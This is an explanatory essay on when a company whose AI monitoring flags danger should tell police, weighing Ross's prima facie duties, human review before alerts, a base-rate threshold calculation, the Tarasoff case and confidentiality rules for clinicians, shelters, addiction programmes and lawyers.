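# Human review when an AI must decide whether to tell police about a danger

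## Why telling police, or not telling them, can wrong someone

Some AI systems monitor people and can detect signs that someone is about to come to harm. Chatbot companies scan conversations for plans of violence, schools run software that looks for guns in camera footage, and some phones and cars detect crashes. When such a system flags a danger, someone has to decide whether to tell police. The monitored person is the user, patient, pupil or resident whose words, body or surroundings the system observes. A police referral means passing information about that person to police who have not asked for it.

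*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a chatbot company can do harm either by telling police about a user or by staying silent. A referral may lead police to investigate someone who merely confided dangerous thoughts. Silence may leave real violence unprevented. The killing of eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 made that fear concrete, because OpenAI had suspended the killer's account months earlier without notifying police.

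### The duties in conflict

Anyone who learns of a planned killing and could prevent it with a phone call has a strong reason to make the call, even if the possible victim is a stranger. But the monitored person also has a claim to protection, including from the alert itself, because officers who arrive expecting a gunman may hurt someone who never had a gun.

Telling police can also wrong someone by breaking a confidence. The American Medical Association's code of ethics grounds medical secrecy in trust, because patients should feel free to disclose sensitive matters so that doctors can treat them properly. A doctor who calls the police therefore reveals one patient's secret and may also make other patients less willing to talk. Whether a chatbot company owes its users similar confidentiality is debatable. Cheon and colleagues point out that the companies have no professional duty of confidentiality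 and that automated systems usually read the conversations first. They still start from the rule that a company should use a conversation only to answer the user, but they say that they chose this norm themselves and did not find it among users.

The AMA's *Privacy in Health Care* (2024) lists four aspects of privacy: personal space, personal data, personal choices (including religious ones), and relationships with family and intimates. A single police visit can intrude on all four if officers enter someone's home, read their messages, learn their beliefs and question their spouse. An arrest takes away their liberty as well. Police also sometimes make a lawful demand for information, and the duty to obey it may conflict with the duty to keep a confidence.

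Moral philosophers disagree about what to do when duties clash. Immanuel Kant held that some duties, such as telling the truth and keeping promises, have no exceptions. G. E. Moore held that there is only one basic duty, to bring about the most good. In *The Right and the Good*, W. D. Ross (1930) rejected both views as too simple. He gave the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident on the way. Ross argued that this person ought to break the promise because relieving distress is, in these circumstances, more of a duty than keeping the appointment, an explanation that does not require calculating the total good.

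Ross called each of the competing considerations a prima facie duty. An act is a prima facie duty if something about it, such as that it keeps a promise, would make it a duty proper if nothing else about the act mattered morally. He apologised for the phrase, because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out false, and he meant a real feature of the situation. He compared these duties to gravity, which tends to move a body one way, though the body's actual path depends on all the forces acting on it.

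Ross's list covers most of the duties at stake in a police referral. Warning a victim falls under beneficence. Keeping a confidence falls under fidelity, which for Ross includes implicit promises, made when we intentionally lead others to count on us. A company that markets its chatbot as a private confidant has arguably made such a promise, though it promises less if it tells users clearly when it will call the police. Sparing a harmless person an arrest falls under the duty not to injure others. Ross grounds the duty to obey the law in gratitude for the benefits of living under it, an implicit promise that comes with residence, and the general good that laws do.

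Ross thought the duty not to injure was more binding than the duty to do good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) adds that, on his view, only a very substantial benefit can justify an injury. Someone who reports a harmless person harms them by sending the police, while someone who stays silent about an attacker fails to prevent harm by somebody else. If the harms are equal, Ross's ranking makes the mistaken report worse. But a death is so much worse than a needless police visit that the ranking gives little help in deciding whether to report a real danger.

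In Ross's theory, an outweighed duty stays in force. Someone who rightly breaks a promise still feels compunction and still has a duty to "make up somehow" to the person let down. Ross was not writing about police, but by the same reasoning a justified referral leaves a duty to pass on no more than the danger requires and to explain the disclosure to the monitored person afterwards. The AMA similarly tells doctors to restrict any disclosure to the minimum necessary and to notify the patient when feasible. Cheon and colleagues ask the same restraint of AI companies and recommend notifying the person once the risk has passed, since an earlier warning could defeat the purpose of the referral.

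Ross offered no general rule for deciding which duty outweighs another. He thought we can only study the situation, form a considered opinion and accept that we run a moral risk whichever way we act. He also distinguished the right act from the blameless one. A reviewer who reports a harmless person on good evidence may deserve no blame, even if nobody who knew all the facts would call the report right. The political philosopher John Rawls thought such a theory was only half finished. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected that rational discussion ends if we have no criteria for weighing principles against one another.

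### Four acts that differ in law

A company may have a record of a conversation in which a user describes a coming attack. It can send the conversation to police unasked, keep quiet, refuse a detective's request for it, or tell the detective that no such conversation exists. The last three carry very different legal risks, though people often group them together as "not cooperating". Withholding includes keeping quiet and refusing, but not lying.

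Volunteering information to police risks wronging the monitored person, because a privacy law or a contract may forbid the disclosure. In the US, the federal Stored Communications Act governs when email and similar providers may hand over what they store. It does, however, allow them to disclose content to the government in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury, though it does not require them to. Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the statute applies directly to chatbot companies. They also note that US providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material on their services once they know of it.

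People in the United States can usually stay silent about a danger without being prosecuted. The nearest federal offence is misprision of felony, the concealment of a serious crime. *Misprision of Felony* (2026), a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, requires proof that somebody committed a federal felony and that the defendant knew of it, knew it was a felony, failed to notify a federal authority as soon as possible, and took some active step to conceal it. Failing to report is not a crime by itself. The offence also covers only felonies already committed, so it doesn't apply to an attack that someone only fears, unless the preparations are themselves a felony.

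One case is a reason for some caution. In 2007 another federal appeals court, the First Circuit, considered a Puerto Rico police officer who had given drug agents an accurate anonymous tip about a crime he was involved in, then refused to tell them more. *First Circuit Allows Guilty Plea for Misprision to Stand* (2008), a law school's case comment, reports that the court upheld his conviction without proof of any act of concealment. But the officer had pleaded guilty, so he had to show a plain error on appeal, and his job obliged him to disclose crimes. The ruling is a weak precedent for a company without such a duty. Anyone who owes a duty to protect, as therapists do in many US states under law that began with California's Tarasoff case, is more likely to be sued than prosecuted. The law may differ in other countries.

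The risk of refusing a police request depends on its legal force. A company can usually refuse a detective's informal request, but defying a valid court order can bring penalties for contempt. The constitutional right to silence protects people from incriminating themselves, so it does little to help a company guarding a customer's words. There is still a lawful way to resist. In an older version of its code, the AMA (2013) told doctors facing a legal demand to notify the patient, disclose only the minimum the law required and argue for confidentiality.

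Lying is by far the most dangerous of the four. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), federal agents had visited a union officer, James Brogan, at home and asked whether he had taken cash or gifts from a company whose workers the union represented. He falsely answered "no", a federal crime that then carried up to five years in prison. Lower courts had often excused a simple denial of guilt, but the U.S. Supreme Court refused to, reasoning that the right to remain silent does not include a right to lie. Prosecutors have been more lenient in practice. *False Statements to a Federal Investigator*, an archived Justice Department manual, describes a policy of not charging suspects who merely deny guilt, though prosecutors are supposed to interpret it narrowly. A company that invents an account of what its records contain is unlikely to be able to rely on this policy.

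### Before, during or after the alert

A person can review an AI system's alert to police in one of three ways. In the first, which engineers and lawyers call a human in the loop, the system cannot alert police until a person approves. In the second, the system sends the alert unless a person cancels it in time. In the third, the system sends the alert at once and a person reviews it afterwards.

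The practical difference shows when the human does nothing, perhaps because she is asleep or has four hundred other flags to read. Under prior approval, no alert goes out, and a real attacker may slip by. With a power to cancel, the alert goes out, and police may turn up at the home of someone harmless. With later review, the police already have the information, whatever the reviewer thinks of it. An overworked reviewer thus produces missed cases under the first arrangement and false alarms under the second. (A false alarm is an alert about someone who posed no danger, and a missed case is a real danger for which no alert went out.)

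Later review can correct the record, prompt an apology and improve the detector, but it cannot undo a night in a cell or what a frightened officer did at the door. By then, the company has also lost control of the information. Cheon and colleagues trace how a conversation that a company passes on to prevent harm can reach prosecutors and courts as evidence for punishment. They therefore require human review before referral, partly because automated judgements err, someone should answer for the decision, and an arrest is hard to reverse.

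The case against requiring human approval before every alert is that death is harder to reverse than an arrest. If a danger will be over in two minutes, an approval that takes ten protects only the person under suspicion. Prior approval is easier to defend when the danger develops over days, as it may when someone writes about an attack planned for next week. Even then, a human in the loop who approves every flag protects no one. Approval helps only if it is meaningful human review, by a person with the information, time, competence and authority to reject what the system proposes.

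### How likely must the danger be?

Decision theory supplies a criterion of the kind Rawls found missing. Let *p* be the probability that the monitored person will really do the harm, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *H* the cost of a missed case. An alert is a mistake only if the person is harmless, which has probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Silence is a mistake only if the person is dangerous, so its expected cost is *pH*. Alerting is the cheaper course when

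*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

and adding *pC* to both sides, then dividing by *C* + *H*, gives

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for telling police is a 50% chance that the danger is real. If a missed case is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. A more serious danger therefore justifies telling police at a lower probability.

A flagged person is much less likely to be dangerous than the detector's accuracy suggests, because real attackers are so rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 of whom are planning an attack. Its detector catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then read every flag, keep 90% of the true ones and remove 99% of the false ones.

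| Stage | Attackers | Harmless people | Attackers as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | about 100 million | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | about 100,000 | 0.009% |
| Kept by the reviewers | about 8 | about 1,000 | 0.8% |

The reviewers in this example are very good, but more than 99% of the 1,008 people left on their list are harmless. Whether the company should report them depends on *H* and *C*. If a missed case counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, and the company should report no one because only 0.8% of the people on the list are dangerous. If a missed case counts 199 times as much, the threshold is 0.5%, and the company should report all of them. For the same user messages, the decision switches from not reporting to reporting at a ratio of about 123.

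The quality of the review matters as much. If reviewers remove only 90% of the false flags, about 10,000 harmless people remain on the list with the 8 attackers. The share of attackers drops to 0.08%, which is too low to justify a report at either ratio. The 0.8% is also only an average, so reviewers need not treat everyone on the list alike. A reviewer who can distinguish someone who has named a target and bought a rifle from someone who has written a line of angry fiction should report the first and drop the second.

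The formula assumes that a correct alert always prevents the harm, which is optimistic about what police can do. If they could stop only half the attacks they were alerted to, half of *H* would occur with or without an alert, and at the ratio of 199 the threshold would rise from 0.5% to about 1%. The 1,008 people would then fall below the threshold again. The formula also leaves out users who stop confiding in anyone after hearing of the arrests, some of whom might have accepted help.

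Weighing needless police visits against deaths requires a moral judgement, because nobody can look up how many visits equal one death. Ross made a similar point against Moore. He argued that anyone choosing between two different kinds of good can rely only on an opinion about which is greater, so a theory that adds up goods avoids this difficulty no better than his own.

Some moral claims may not belong in a sum of expected harms and benefits. Ross imagined that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and that breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. He held that only a much greater difference would justify breaking the promise. Others go further and hold that no total can override certain rights. On their view, a thousand harmless people keep their protection against police intrusion even if eight attackers are on the same list, and a referral needs grounds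 in what the particular person said or did, whatever the expected harms. Cheon and colleagues include part of this view in their criteria. They hold that a referral is justified only if there is a serious danger to life or physical safety and the judgement is based on facts in the conversation itself.

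## How clinicians decide when to break a confidence

Doctors and therapists had to decide when to report a dangerous person long before AI companies did. Patients tell them about violent thoughts in confidence, and sometimes a patient makes clear whom he means to kill. In the United States, the law on what a therapist must do next began with a killing in Berkeley in 1969. The victim's parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court established a duty to protect. Under this duty, a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable care to keep the potential victim safe.

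### What happened to Tatiana Tarasoff

Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California at Berkeley, met Tatiana Tarasoff at folk dancing classes and fell in love with her, but she told him that she did not feel the same. Daley (1975) recounts in *Tarasoff and the Psychotherapist's Duty to Warn* that Poddar became severely depressed, neglected his studies and after some months sought help at the university's hospital, where he saw a psychologist, Lawrence Moore. According to the lawsuit brought by Tarasoff's parents, Poddar told Moore in August 1969 that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could readily have identified her as Tarasoff.

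Moore consulted two psychiatrists at the hospital, who agreed that Poddar belonged in a mental hospital for observation. Moore spoke to two campus police officers and then wrote to their chief, asking for help detaining Poddar. In the letter, which Daley quotes, Moore diagnosed Poddar with acute and severe paranoid schizophrenia and called him a danger to other people and himself. He also mentioned that Poddar at times appeared "quite rational". Officers took Poddar into custody, decided he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tatiana.

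The head of the hospital's psychiatry department, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter. He told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's therapy notes, and to take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents. Poddar persuaded Tatiana's brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and on 27 October, shortly after she came back, he went to her house and killed her.

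Moore broke Poddar's confidence by reporting him to the police about two months before the killing, but this did not protect Tatiana. Her parents sued because nobody had warned the family and because Poddar had gone free. The trial court dismissed the case without hearing evidence, so the California Supreme Court decided only whether the parents' allegations, if true, would support a claim, not whether Moore or anyone else had in fact been negligent.

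In the first of its two rulings in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), the California Supreme Court imposed a duty to warn on therapists who conclude, or should conclude, that a warning is essential to avert danger from a patient. The court also thought the "bungled attempt" to confine Poddar might have put him off therapy and so made him more dangerous, which left those responsible with an obligation to warn Tatiana. On that view, a failed referral can leave the victim worse off than no referral. Daley notes that the court applied this reasoning to the police too.

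The court agreed to hear the case again, and in July 1976 it replaced the duty to warn with a broader duty to protect. Depending on the circumstances, a therapist might satisfy it by warning the victim, telling someone likely to pass the warning on, notifying police, or taking some other step. The court now based the duty on the therapist's relationship with the patient, and it released the police from liability because they had no such relationship with either Poddar or Tatiana. As public employees, the therapists were immune under state law from suit for failing to confine Poddar, but not for failing to warn Tatiana.

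### Why the majority put the victim first

American common law doesn't usually require anyone to control another person's conduct or to warn those it endangers. Courts make exceptions for people in a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. The California Supreme Court noted that other courts had already held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. It saw no reason to treat a patient's violence differently.

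The American Psychiatric Association and other professional societies objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence. They cited research in which therapists expected far more violence than occurred and were wrong more often than right. The majority accepted that prediction is difficult, but answered that a therapist need only show the skill and care normal in the profession, and that a wrong guess does not prove negligence. In this case, the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing correctly.

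The majority also argued that how accurate a prediction must be depends on what is done with it. A year earlier, the same court had required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could lock someone up as a "mentally disordered sex offender". A warning to a possible victim leaves the patient free. In the threshold derived earlier, *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*), *C* is much smaller for a false warning than for a false confinement, so a lower probability of violence justifies a warning. The judges called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save.

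This argument is persuasive for a discreet phone call to the person in danger but weaker for a police referral, because the police can detain people, as Moore's letter asked them to do. A therapist therefore needs more confidence to call the police than to warn the victim, unless only the police can prevent the harm.

The therapists' other objection was that patients will not speak openly to someone who may report them. The majority replied that California's legislature had already weighed this concern. Since 1965, the state's evidence law had lifted the privilege on a patient's words if the patient was dangerous and disclosure was necessary to prevent the harm. The judges acknowledged that this law imposed no duty to disclose, but they took it to show that confidentiality does not always come first. They also cited the American Medical Association's ethical principles of 1957, which allowed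 a doctor to reveal a confidence when necessary to protect the community. They doubted that patients would stay away, because psychiatrists had made a similar prediction in an earlier case about testimony and the court saw no sign that it had come true.

The majority recognised that patients in therapy often voice threats but rarely carry them out, and it did not want therapists to report them routinely. A therapist should disclose a confidence only when necessary to avert the danger, and should do so discreetly, preserving as much of the patient's privacy as the situation allows.

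### The dissents

Justice William Clark argued that the duty would increase violence. He thought people who might become violent would avoid therapists or hold back the thoughts they most needed to discuss, and that a therapist who broke a confidence would destroy the trust on which treatment depends. He cited a survey in which five out of seven people said they would be less open with a psychiatrist who could not assure them of confidentiality. The survey measured what people expected to do, which may differ from what they do when they are ill and need help.

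Clark also thought the duty would distort therapists' judgement. A therapist who stays silent before a killing may face a ruinous lawsuit, while one who reports a harmless patient risks much less. Clark expected therapists to protect themselves when in doubt by warning more often and committing more patients to hospital. He quoted an estimate that hospitals already confined as many as twenty harmless people for every one who would commit a violent act. At that ratio, even if confinement always prevented violence, it would be justified only if failing to confine a violent person were more than twenty times as bad as confining a harmless one.

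The dissent cites a natural experiment involving 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged so dangerous that they needed maximum-security hospitals. A US Supreme Court decision forced their transfer to civil hospitals. Over the next year, only seven did or threatened anything serious enough to return them to maximum security. By then, a fifth had returned to the community, and more than half had agreed to stay as voluntary patients.

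Those results count strongly against the psychiatrists who had insisted on maximum security. But most of the 989 patients were still in hospital, so the results don't show that only seven would have been violent without any supervision. They also have little bearing on a therapist like Moore, who had heard a patient announce a plan to kill a particular person. And because the figures cover only patients whom psychiatrists had called dangerous, they leave out the dangerous patients whom psychiatrists missed.

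Justice Stanley Mosk took a position between Clark and the majority. He agreed that a therapist who actually predicts violence should have a duty to warn, but he would not hold a therapist liable for failing to predict it. He reasoned that a court can't sensibly ask whether a therapist met the profession's standard for predicting violence if the profession has no reliable way to predict it. He also doubted that the therapists should have been required to do more than notify the police.

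The choice between the majority's rule and Mosk's matters for anyone who monitors many people. Mosk's rule applies only after somebody has recognised a danger, while the majority's also covers a danger that a competent professional should have recognised, which gives the professional a reason to look for it.

### Required and permitted disclosure

Most US states followed California in some form, by court ruling or statute. In an economics dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, Edwards (2011) compared the states' rules and found that they differ in which professions they cover, how serious a threat must be, how clearly the therapist must be able to identify the victim, and whom the therapist should tell.

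Some states made their rule narrower than the *Tarasoff* duty. In Arizona, the duty applies only if the patient has communicated an explicit threat of imminent serious injury or death against an identifiable victim and appears to have the intent and ability to carry it out. Utah required an actual threat of physical violence against someone the therapist could reasonably identify. Under either rule, a therapist who misses a danger that the patient never put into words is unlikely to be held liable. California's Supreme Court limited the duty to cases with a clearly defined victim or class of victims in 1980, and the state also has a statutory version of the duty in section 43.92 of its Civil Code.

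Eleven other states, by Edwards's count, permitted disclosure but did not require it. In these states, which included Connecticut, Florida and Texas, a therapist who believed that a patient was about to hurt someone could break the confidence without penalty. Virginia's highest court rejected the *Tarasoff* duty outright, and five states had no law on the subject.

If the law permits disclosure but doesn't require it, a therapist who is unsure can keep working with a patient whose threats she thinks are empty, and the law protects her if she decides to disclose. Requiring disclosure protects the victim when a therapist would rather not get involved, but it also gives her a reason to report patients she believes are harmless. The federal emergency exception for email providers permits disclosure without requiring it.

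### Did the duty to warn increase homicides?

Edwards tried to test Clark's prediction by using the fact that states adopted their rules at different times and in different forms. His dissertation compares homicide rates in each state before and after its law changed, using death-certificate data from 1981 to 2003. In simplified form, he estimated

ln *h* = *αM* + *βD* + controls,

where *h* is a state's homicide rate in a given year, *M* is 1 if the state then required therapists to warn and 0 if it did not, and *D* does the same for permitted disclosure. The controls remove permanent differences between states, national trends, and each state's own steady trend. They also include such things as unemployment, police spending, suicide rates and a measure of cocaine use.

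Edwards first estimated that a mandatory duty to warn was associated with a homicide rate about 5% higher. The published version, *Doing Their Duty* (2014), puts the increase at 0.4 homicides per 100,000 people and attributes it to the laws. The proposed explanation, largely Clark's, is that some patients avoid treatment or conceal their violent thoughts, and some therapists avoid risky patients.

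Several checks support the result. The effect was about seven percentage points larger in police data that excluded killings by strangers, which fits the theory because the duty usually concerns victims the therapist can identify. Edwards found almost no effect on manslaughter, which is unplanned and so unlikely to come up in therapy beforehand. When he tried the same method on car theft, larceny and robbery, he found about as many significant results as chance would produce.

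The size of the effect is hard to believe, though. Edwards cites a British estimate that people in recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share were similar and this group accounted for the whole effect, its killings would have had to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. Edwards thinks the affected group is larger, since it includes people who would have sought treatment under a different law. He may be right, but his data do not show who stopped seeing a therapist or what anybody concealed.

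Surveys of therapists provide limited evidence. In a 1978 survey, a quarter reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence, and in a 1993 survey, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to share sensitive information. Edwards himself warns that therapists have a motive to exaggerate the harm done by a law that exposes them to lawsuits.

Timing is another weakness, because about half the states had adopted some version of the duty by 1986, and crack cocaine drove many inner-city homicides in the same decade. Edwards had no consistent measure of cocaine use, so he combined drug-related deaths for the earlier years with federal arrests for the later ones. If crack affected the adopting states more, his controls may not have fully removed its effect.

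Edwards recommends replacing mandatory duties with permitted disclosure or no duty at all. His results give little support to permitted disclosure, because his estimates for states with that rule were too imprecise to show whether homicides rose or fell. The study is a good reason to doubt that forcing therapists to warn saves lives overall, but the 5% figure deserves much less confidence.

### Canada's three factors

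Canada's leading case involved lawyer-client privilege, which has even stronger legal protection than a therapist's confidences. A defence lawyer had hired a psychiatrist, whose report indicated that the accused man was planning a murder. The psychiatrist asked the courts for permission to give the report to the authorities. In *Jones v. Smith* (1999), usually cited as *Smith v. Jones*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the privilege must yield when an identifiable person or group faces an imminent risk of death or serious bodily harm. Courts should consider how clear, serious and imminent the danger is, weigh each factor as the case requires, and limit any disclosure. A law review comment, also titled *Smith v. Jones*, notes with unease that the secrets clients most want to keep are among those most exposed to this exception.

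Poddar's case shows why the weights need to vary. The danger was serious, and Moore could work out who the victim was. But it was hardly imminent in August, because Tatiana was in Brazil and not due back for weeks. A therapist who insisted on imminence would have waited, and by October Poddar had left therapy. When a threat is clear and grave, its timing may matter mainly for choosing the response, because if the danger is weeks away, there is time to try something gentler than calling the police.

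The psychiatrist in *Smith v. Jones* got a court's permission before disclosing anything, which is about as thorough as human review can be, but slow. According to a later judgment quoted by the legal research company Alexi, the Supreme Court recognised a possible exception that would let someone call the police without waiting for a court when the danger is immediate and serious.

### Police first, names later

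The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, limits disclosure by treating the decision to report an attack separately from the decision to identify the patient. A hospital that treats a gunshot victim may need to tell police that an armed attacker is nearby. But as the GMC's *Reporting gunshot and knife wounds* explains, patients may avoid medical help if they expect doctors to disclose their information without consent.

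The GMC's *Confidentiality* (2009) told staff to inform the police whenever someone arrived with a gunshot wound, so that officers could assess the risk of another attack on the patient, at the hospital or near the original scene. It also covered knife wounds from attacks, but not from accidents or self-harm. Medical Protection, which advises doctors on legal matters, explained that the first call should not usually include the patient's name or address. Whether to disclose those was a separate decision. According to the MDU (2022), another such organisation, doctors should usually seek the patient's consent before disclosing their identity, and if the patient refuses, may disclose it only in the public interest or under a court order.

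The GMC replaced the 2009 guidance in 2017. Bevan Brittan, a law firm, reported that the revision made clear that even the first call is a matter of professional judgement and not always mandatory. Five years later, the MDU was still telling doctors that they "must" report knife attacks. A busy doctor who reads only the shorter advice could easily think she has no choice. Doctors do have no choice in a few situations. The MDU's *Disclosure without consent* lists a legal duty to report information that could help prevent terrorism, and a duty to give police, if they ask, the name and address of a driver suspected of a traffic offence.

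Reporting the event without identifying the person works well for wounds, because police can look for a gunman near the hospital before they know whom he shot. It works less well for threats. If a therapist reports that an unnamed patient wants to kill an unnamed woman, police can do almost nothing. It is more useful to tell them the threat, the identities of the patient and the woman, and the likely timing, and to withhold the rest of what the patient said in therapy.

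### How Moore could have handled it

Moore did well to consult two colleagues before acting, which gave them a chance to catch a mistake. He also did well to tell the police that Poddar could seem rational. If he had followed "disclose the minimum" strictly, he might have left out that medical detail, which was the one the officers most needed when they interviewed Poddar.

Moore's choice of response is more doubtful. The professional societies in the *Tarasoff* case preferred to commit a dangerous patient rather than warn the victim, but the California Supreme Court pointed out that a warning often intrudes on the patient much less than commitment does. Moore could also have asked Poddar to agree to a warning, as the GMC advises when asking is safe. A warning would have had a fair chance of working, because Tatiana could have avoided Poddar and her brother would presumably not have moved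 in with him.

Whatever Moore should have done in August, the first plan failed when the police released Poddar. The danger remained, so someone needed to choose another plan. Powelson instead closed the matter and ordered the records destroyed. Those records would have helped a later clinician judge the danger, and would have helped Poddar if Moore had misunderstood him.

Moore said he had to obey his superior, Powelson. The parents answered that his duty to the person in danger came first. The court left this conflict unresolved because it did not know exactly what Powelson had ordered or whether Powelson had authority over Moore's decisions about his patients.

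### What the duty takes for granted

The law imposes the duty to protect on people licensed to treat patients. It judges them by the skill normal in their profession, which assumes that the profession trains its members to assess danger. The duty also depends on the clinician's relationship with the patient. Moore had seen Poddar seven times before he wrote to the police, and he could have raised the threat with him again. A stranger who overheard the same words would ordinarily have had no duty to act.

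*Tarasoff* bases therapists' responsibility on their relationship with the patient, but some critics think that relationship supports a different duty. *Tarasoff as a Duty to Treat*, a law review article, argues that a therapist who knows that a patient has threatened someone and has begun to act on the threat should have to treat or commit him. Unlike treatment, warning the victim or calling the police takes no professional skill, so the article argues that therapists should have to do so only if ordinary people have the same duty.

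The duty also relies on personal liability. The parents sued Moore, Powelson and their colleagues as well as the university. Clark feared that such lawsuits would frighten therapists into reporting harmless patients, though California generally covered its public employees' legal costs and damages unless they acted in bad faith. Anyone proposing to extend the duty to AI companies has to settle who would be liable when software flags a conversation, an employee reads the transcript and an executive decides what to do.

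## When the duty is to keep information from police

Clinicians have a duty to keep patients' information confidential, but they must sometimes disclose it. Some other helpers in the United States work under stricter rules. A worker at a federally funded domestic-violence shelter who tells a detective that a particular woman is staying there usually breaks the law, even if the detective sincerely wants to help her. Federal law protects addiction patients' records in a similar way, and professional rules require lawyers to keep their clients' secrets. These rules all have exceptions and differ mainly in who may decide that an exception applies.

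### Shelters

Congress funds shelters, hotlines and other services through the Violence Against Women Act (VAWA). Under section 12291(b)(2) of title 34 of the U.S. Code, an organisation that accepts a VAWA grant must not disclose identifying information about anyone who asks for its services, whether or not it helps them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions on the VAWA Confidentiality Provision* (2017), this includes a victim's location and, in a rural area, may include her race or how many children she has.

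The organisation can release the information if the victim gives written, time-limited consent after staff have discussed with her who will see what. It can't make her consent a condition of help. Without her consent, it can release the information only if a statute or a court compels it to. It must then try to notify her and take steps to protect her safety.

A law that merely permits disclosure is therefore not enough. The U.S. Department of Justice treats a court-established duty to warn as a court mandate, so a therapist at a funded shelter can give any warning the duty requires. But in a state that only permits therapists to warn, as Texas did in Edwards's survey of state laws, the same therapist needs the victim's written consent or a court order.

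When police come looking for someone, the department advises shelters to check that they are police, explain that staff can neither confirm nor deny that they serve the person, and offer to discuss what the officers need. If the person is there, staff pass the request on to her, and she can speak to the police herself without signing a release. Staff also may not routinely identify victims to others in the organisation, even to the chief executive of a larger body that runs the shelter.

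### Addiction treatment

Someone who seeks treatment for heroin addiction has to tell strangers about illegal conduct. The federal regulations in the eCFR's *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records* are meant to keep a treatment record from making a patient more vulnerable than a person with the same disorder who never sought help. They apply to federally assisted programmes that offer addiction treatment, and generally not to an emergency-room doctor who treats an overdose.

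*Confidentiality of records*, section 290dd-2 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, allows a programme to disclose a record with the patient's written consent, or to medical personnel in a genuine medical emergency. The emergency exception does not cover police, so disclosing a record to them without consent usually requires a court to find good cause, such as the need to avert a substantial risk of death or serious bodily harm.

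The regulations let staff go straight to police about a crime, or a threat to commit one, on the programme's premises or against its personnel. If a patient threatens a counsellor, she can immediately give officers his name, address and last known whereabouts. If he threatens his wife at home instead, the counsellor needs a court order to disclose what he said in treatment. She may still be able to warn the wife without revealing that he is a patient, because the restriction on disclosure covers information that would identify him as having a substance use disorder. The danger alone can't justify treating the two threats differently, since a wife at home may be less safe than a counsellor with colleagues nearby.

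Police who want a record to prosecute a patient face a harder test. Under the eCFR's *Court Orders Authorizing Use and Disclosure*, a judge must find that the crime is extremely serious, that the record is reasonably likely to be of substantial value, and that there is no other effective way to get the information. The judge must also weigh the public interest against the harm to the patient and to the programme's ability to treat others. The application refers to the patient by a fictitious name, such as John Doe, and the programme has a right to appear with its own lawyer.

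Even if the police win, the order only lifts the prohibition on handing over the record. To compel a programme that doesn't want to hand it over, they need both the order and a subpoena or similar legal demand.

The protection continues after the record leaves the programme. Without the patient's consent or a court order, police can't use it in an investigation or to apply for a warrant, and prosecutors can't use it as evidence against the patient. Cheon and colleagues argue that using an AI conversation for punishment needs its own justification, even if the company was right to report it. A rule like the one for addiction records would apply that principle by letting a company report a danger without also supplying evidence for a prosecution.

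### Lawyers

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct that states adapt. Under its *Rule 1.6*, a lawyer may reveal a client's information with the client's informed consent, or without it as far as she reasonably believes necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". She may also reveal information to comply with a court order or other laws. A lawyer can thus decide alone that a danger justifies disclosure, whereas an addiction programme would need a judge to decide.

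The model rule also lets her stay silent. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) instead requires lawyers to disclose what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. The D.C. Bar permits disclosure if a criminal act is likely to cause such harm. This standard requires less certainty but excludes dangers that involve no crime.

The ABA once required the harm to be imminent as well. FindLaw, a legal website, illustrated the problem with the example of a lawyer who learns that a company has dumped plutonium that will eventually poison groundwater. Under the old rule, she had to keep quiet because the deaths might be years away. The ABA dropped the requirement in the early 2000s. Poddar's case supports the change, since his threat was not imminent when Moore heard it.

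### Who gains from the secrecy

Defenders of these rules usually argue, as Justice Clark did for therapists, that people at risk stop asking for help if their helpers inform on them. In the official comment on its rule, which the law firm McGuireWoods quotes, the ABA argues that confidentiality encourages clients to seek legal help and speak frankly, even about embarrassing or damaging matters, so that the lawyer can advise them against doing wrong.

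That is a plausible prediction from the profession's own association, not a measurement of how many clients would stay away. The California Supreme Court doubted a similar prediction about psychiatric patients. The case for confidentiality at shelters is stronger because it doesn't depend only on how future clients might react. A violent man who learns a woman's address can go there right away. According to VictimLaw, many states also let victims use a substitute address so that abusers can't easily trace them.

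Secrecy can harm people outside the relationship. Before the ABA changed its rule, a lawyer whose client had confessed to a past crime generally could not reveal the confession to free another man convicted of that crime. A provision of the U.S. Code on victims' conversations with counsellors acknowledges that absolute secrecy might deny a defendant evidence of his innocence. VictimLaw explains that some states therefore let a judge weigh the value of the evidence to the defendant against the victim's need for confidentiality.

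### Criminals who pose as police

Technology companies usually require a warrant or subpoena before giving police a customer's data, but the Stored Communications Act lets them disclose it without one in an emergency. KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that criminals were exploiting this exception by breaking into the email accounts of police departments and government agencies and using them to send forged emergency requests to phone companies, internet providers and social media companies.

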